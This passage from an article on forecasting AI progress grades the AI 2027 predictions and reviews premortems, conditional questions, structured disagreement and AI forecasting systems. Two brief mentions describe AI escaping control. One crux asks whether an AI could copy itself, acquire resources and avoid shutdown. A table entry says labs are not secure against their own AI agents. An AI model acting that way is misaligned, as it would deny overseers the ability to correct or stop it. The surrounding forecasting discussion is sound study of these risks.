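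*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same team, raised the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Progress may have sped up, but the team also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified, but the best model had reached only 74.5%. Some of the increase could therefore come from dropping those predictions.

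The pace leaves out most of what *AI 2027* predicted about governments and laboratories, and there the results are more mixed.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Its authors' assessment |
|---|---|
| The leading American company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The lead was 0–2 months |
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025 | OpenAI had about $20 billion |
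| China's government merges its AI projects and gives priority to computing power by mid-2026 | It had probably not happened |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About right; one index shows a gap of four months |
| The leading company can protect itself from criminal groups and disgruntled staff by mid-2026 | Probably not, because Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against their own AI agents |
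| The public pays much more attention to AI | The team's largest error; the chosen survey shows no progress |

The team wonders whether it picked a poor survey for measuring public attention, because AI seems to be a bigger subject than it was a year earlier. The survey may have been a poor choice, but forecasters who can replace a measure after seeing the result will seldom find that they were wrong. The scores would be more convincing if independent graders assigned them using rules fixed in advance.

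Practice with scenarios does not seem to make people bad at ordinary forecasting questions. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, came 16th of 413 and Kokotajlo came 41st, according to the AI Futures Project. The project's staff did especially well on Cybench and on public concern, which other respondents overestimated by more. But the ranking includes only staff who agreed to be named, so it may overstate how well the group did.

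In its later update, the team also decided that its dates would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. Some members had already been assuming this, and others had not thought about it much. The new dates are clearer, but the team deliberately left out government action, which may be what a reader most wants to know about.

### Imagining that the forecast has failed

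A quicker method is to assume failure and explain it. Members of a group imagine that the closing date has passed and their forecast was badly wrong. Each person writes down reasons alone, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the others, and then the group compares lists. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized this method, which he called a "premortem", as a way to check plans before they begin.

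Supporters often cite an experiment on "prospective hindsight" that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. They asked people to explain events and varied whether the event lay in the past or the future and whether it was certain to occur. People gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when they took the event as certain. Placing it in the past made little difference by itself.

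The experiments on prospective hindsight measured how many reasons people gave and of what kind, but not whether the reasons were correct. They therefore do not support Klein's later claim that it makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. A person who lists ten causes of failure instead of eight may have added two wrong ones. In a later comparison, Klein and his colleagues found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. This helps people who were too confident, but a change in confidence does not measure accuracy either.

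The method can also push a forecast toward whatever outcome the group imagines. If everybody explains why AI progress was slower than expected, they will probably lower the forecast, so they should also explain a result far above it. Someone who had imagined a surprisingly high Cybench score might have realised that a single company willing to publish would be enough to produce one.

### Conditional questions

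A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a country will pass an AI safety law next year. She then gives a 30% chance if there is a serious AI accident and 5% if there isn't. These answers are consistent only if she thinks an accident has a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If she believes the chance is 50%, her forecast for the law should be 17.5%. In that case, the conditional questions have revealed that her original forecast left out most of the risk of an accident.

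The answer to a conditional question doesn't necessarily show that one event would cause the other. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helps the Democrats win, even if their victory does no harm. Similarly, accidents might be more common in years with new AI laws because accidents lead to laws. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can't rerun an election, but they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

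### Structured disagreement

Conditional questions can also show people why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, 22 people discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate was 20% among the concerned participants, all domain experts, and 0.12% among the sceptics, mostly superforecasters. Both groups looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

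Neither side moved much towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Most of the disagreement therefore concerned things that short-term questions would not settle.

The two groups' forecasts were closer than those for 2100 when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population. The medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the dispute may have been about when AI would become dangerous, which the forecasts for 2100 didn't show. But the question had also become broader, so timing can't explain all of the convergence.

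Nobody can yet say whether these discussions made the forecasts more accurate, because the main question is about 2100. For questions that resolve soon, taking the median of the forecasts improves accuracy even without discussion. A typical risk of structured disagreement is that participants spend weeks on the points that divide them and never examine an assumption they share. For example, if a sceptic and a pessimist had both assumed in 2021 that companies would restrict access to powerful AI, they would have had no reason to argue about that assumption.

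### AI forecasting systems

An AI forecasting system is usually a leading language model inside a scaffold that makes it do research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one from the company FutureSearch. When asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, the system sent several agents to search the web. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%.

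In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Some ForecastBench questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction platforms. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

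The institute cautions that the results do not prove that Cassi's system was as accurate as the superforecasters. A test for a difference in accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which means only that the data are compatible with equal accuracy. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing the systems with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment's business depends on human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute accepts the objection and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

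*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, raises a different problem. Entrants receive the current market price with each platform question. Among the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A program that copied the price would have done about as well as either, so a good score on these questions is weak evidence of independent insight.

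Live contests don't rely on the old human baseline. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat AI systems in four successive quarters up to mid-2025, by the widest margin in the last quarter. A year later the contest was much closer. In the Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Telling the Future* (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. Preseen's system had fallen to 40th at one point in the summer.

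AI systems are still weak at conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that in a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran in about 2025, the systems of the time did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought in late 2026 that the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a better test. Until that test has results, a system's good place in the Metaculus Cup is little reason to trust its answer about what a new law would do.

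AI systems have also shared people's blind spot about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, both human and AI superforecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution in September. According to the institute's experts, telling a system to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't fix this, because the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow. This is much the same failure as extending each curve separately.

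These results also do not show whether an AI system can notice a question that nobody has asked. ForecastBench and the Cup both supply the questions. Cassi's system writes smaller questions, but only to help answer the one it is given, and Telling the Future notes that such systems sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. A fairer test would give a system only material from before a certain date and ask it to write the twenty questions that most need an answer. Judges could then mark how many of the questions later mattered, without knowing which lists came from people. Such a test is harder to run than a forecasting contest, partly because the judges would have to agree on what mattered, and nobody seems to have published one. AI systems can draft hundreds of scenarios quickly and cheaply, so they could turn out to be good at finding these questions.

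### One forecast, checked step by step

Suppose a forecaster predicts in January that the best score on a benchmark of hacking tasks will rise from 50% to 65% by December. These numbers are invented.

She begins by checking the baseline. The 50% score is five months old, and a newer model has scored 60%. Adding her original 15 points to the newer score would give 75%.

She then projects the best score forward from the past year, when it rose from 30% to 60%. She uses log-odds, which are usually a better guide than percentage points near the top of the scale. They rose by 1.25 over the year, and the same rise again would give a score of 84%, compared with 90% if the score rose by another 30 points. If 5% of the tasks are faulty and impossible to pass, the log-odds projection is 82%.

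Next she rereads the question. It allows any scaffold, but so did the earlier records, so she doesn't raise her forecast to account for better software. She also asks what could stop progress and whether developers have a way around it. Then she imagines that her forecast has failed, first with a December score of 65% and then with one of 95%, and writes down possible explanations. The low score could occur because no laboratory published its results or because the maintainers replaced the easier tasks. The high score could occur because one company released a model trained specifically for security work. She keeps 82% as her median and widens her range to 68–93%.

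So far she has only improved her forecast of a benchmark score. People can agree on a score and still disagree about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this point about dates for human-level AI. She therefore asks who would use the ability. If finding a flaw takes 30% of a defender's time and repairing it takes the rest, instant discovery makes the defender only 1.4 times as fast. An attacker who spends 80% of his time finding flaws, and has nothing to repair, could become up to five times as fast. The same score could therefore help attackers much more than defenders, at least until repairs become faster too.

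Finally, she writes out the year one quarter at a time. In spring, a company has a model that scores 75% and must decide who may use it. By summer, criminals and the customers' insurers have heard about the model. It now seems implausible that the company would sell it to everyone and nobody would object. She turns this into a conditional question and gives a 60% chance that some leading company will restrict access if the score passes 80%, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. She thinks the score has a 55% chance of passing 80%, so the overall chance of a restriction is 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 20% = 42%.

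She does not lower the benchmark forecast for this reaction, because a company can publish a score and still limit who uses the model. Even a month's pause in training would lower the December figure by only about two points. A restriction would affect the defenders far more than it would affect the forecast, since they might have to wait for access while attackers look for another model.
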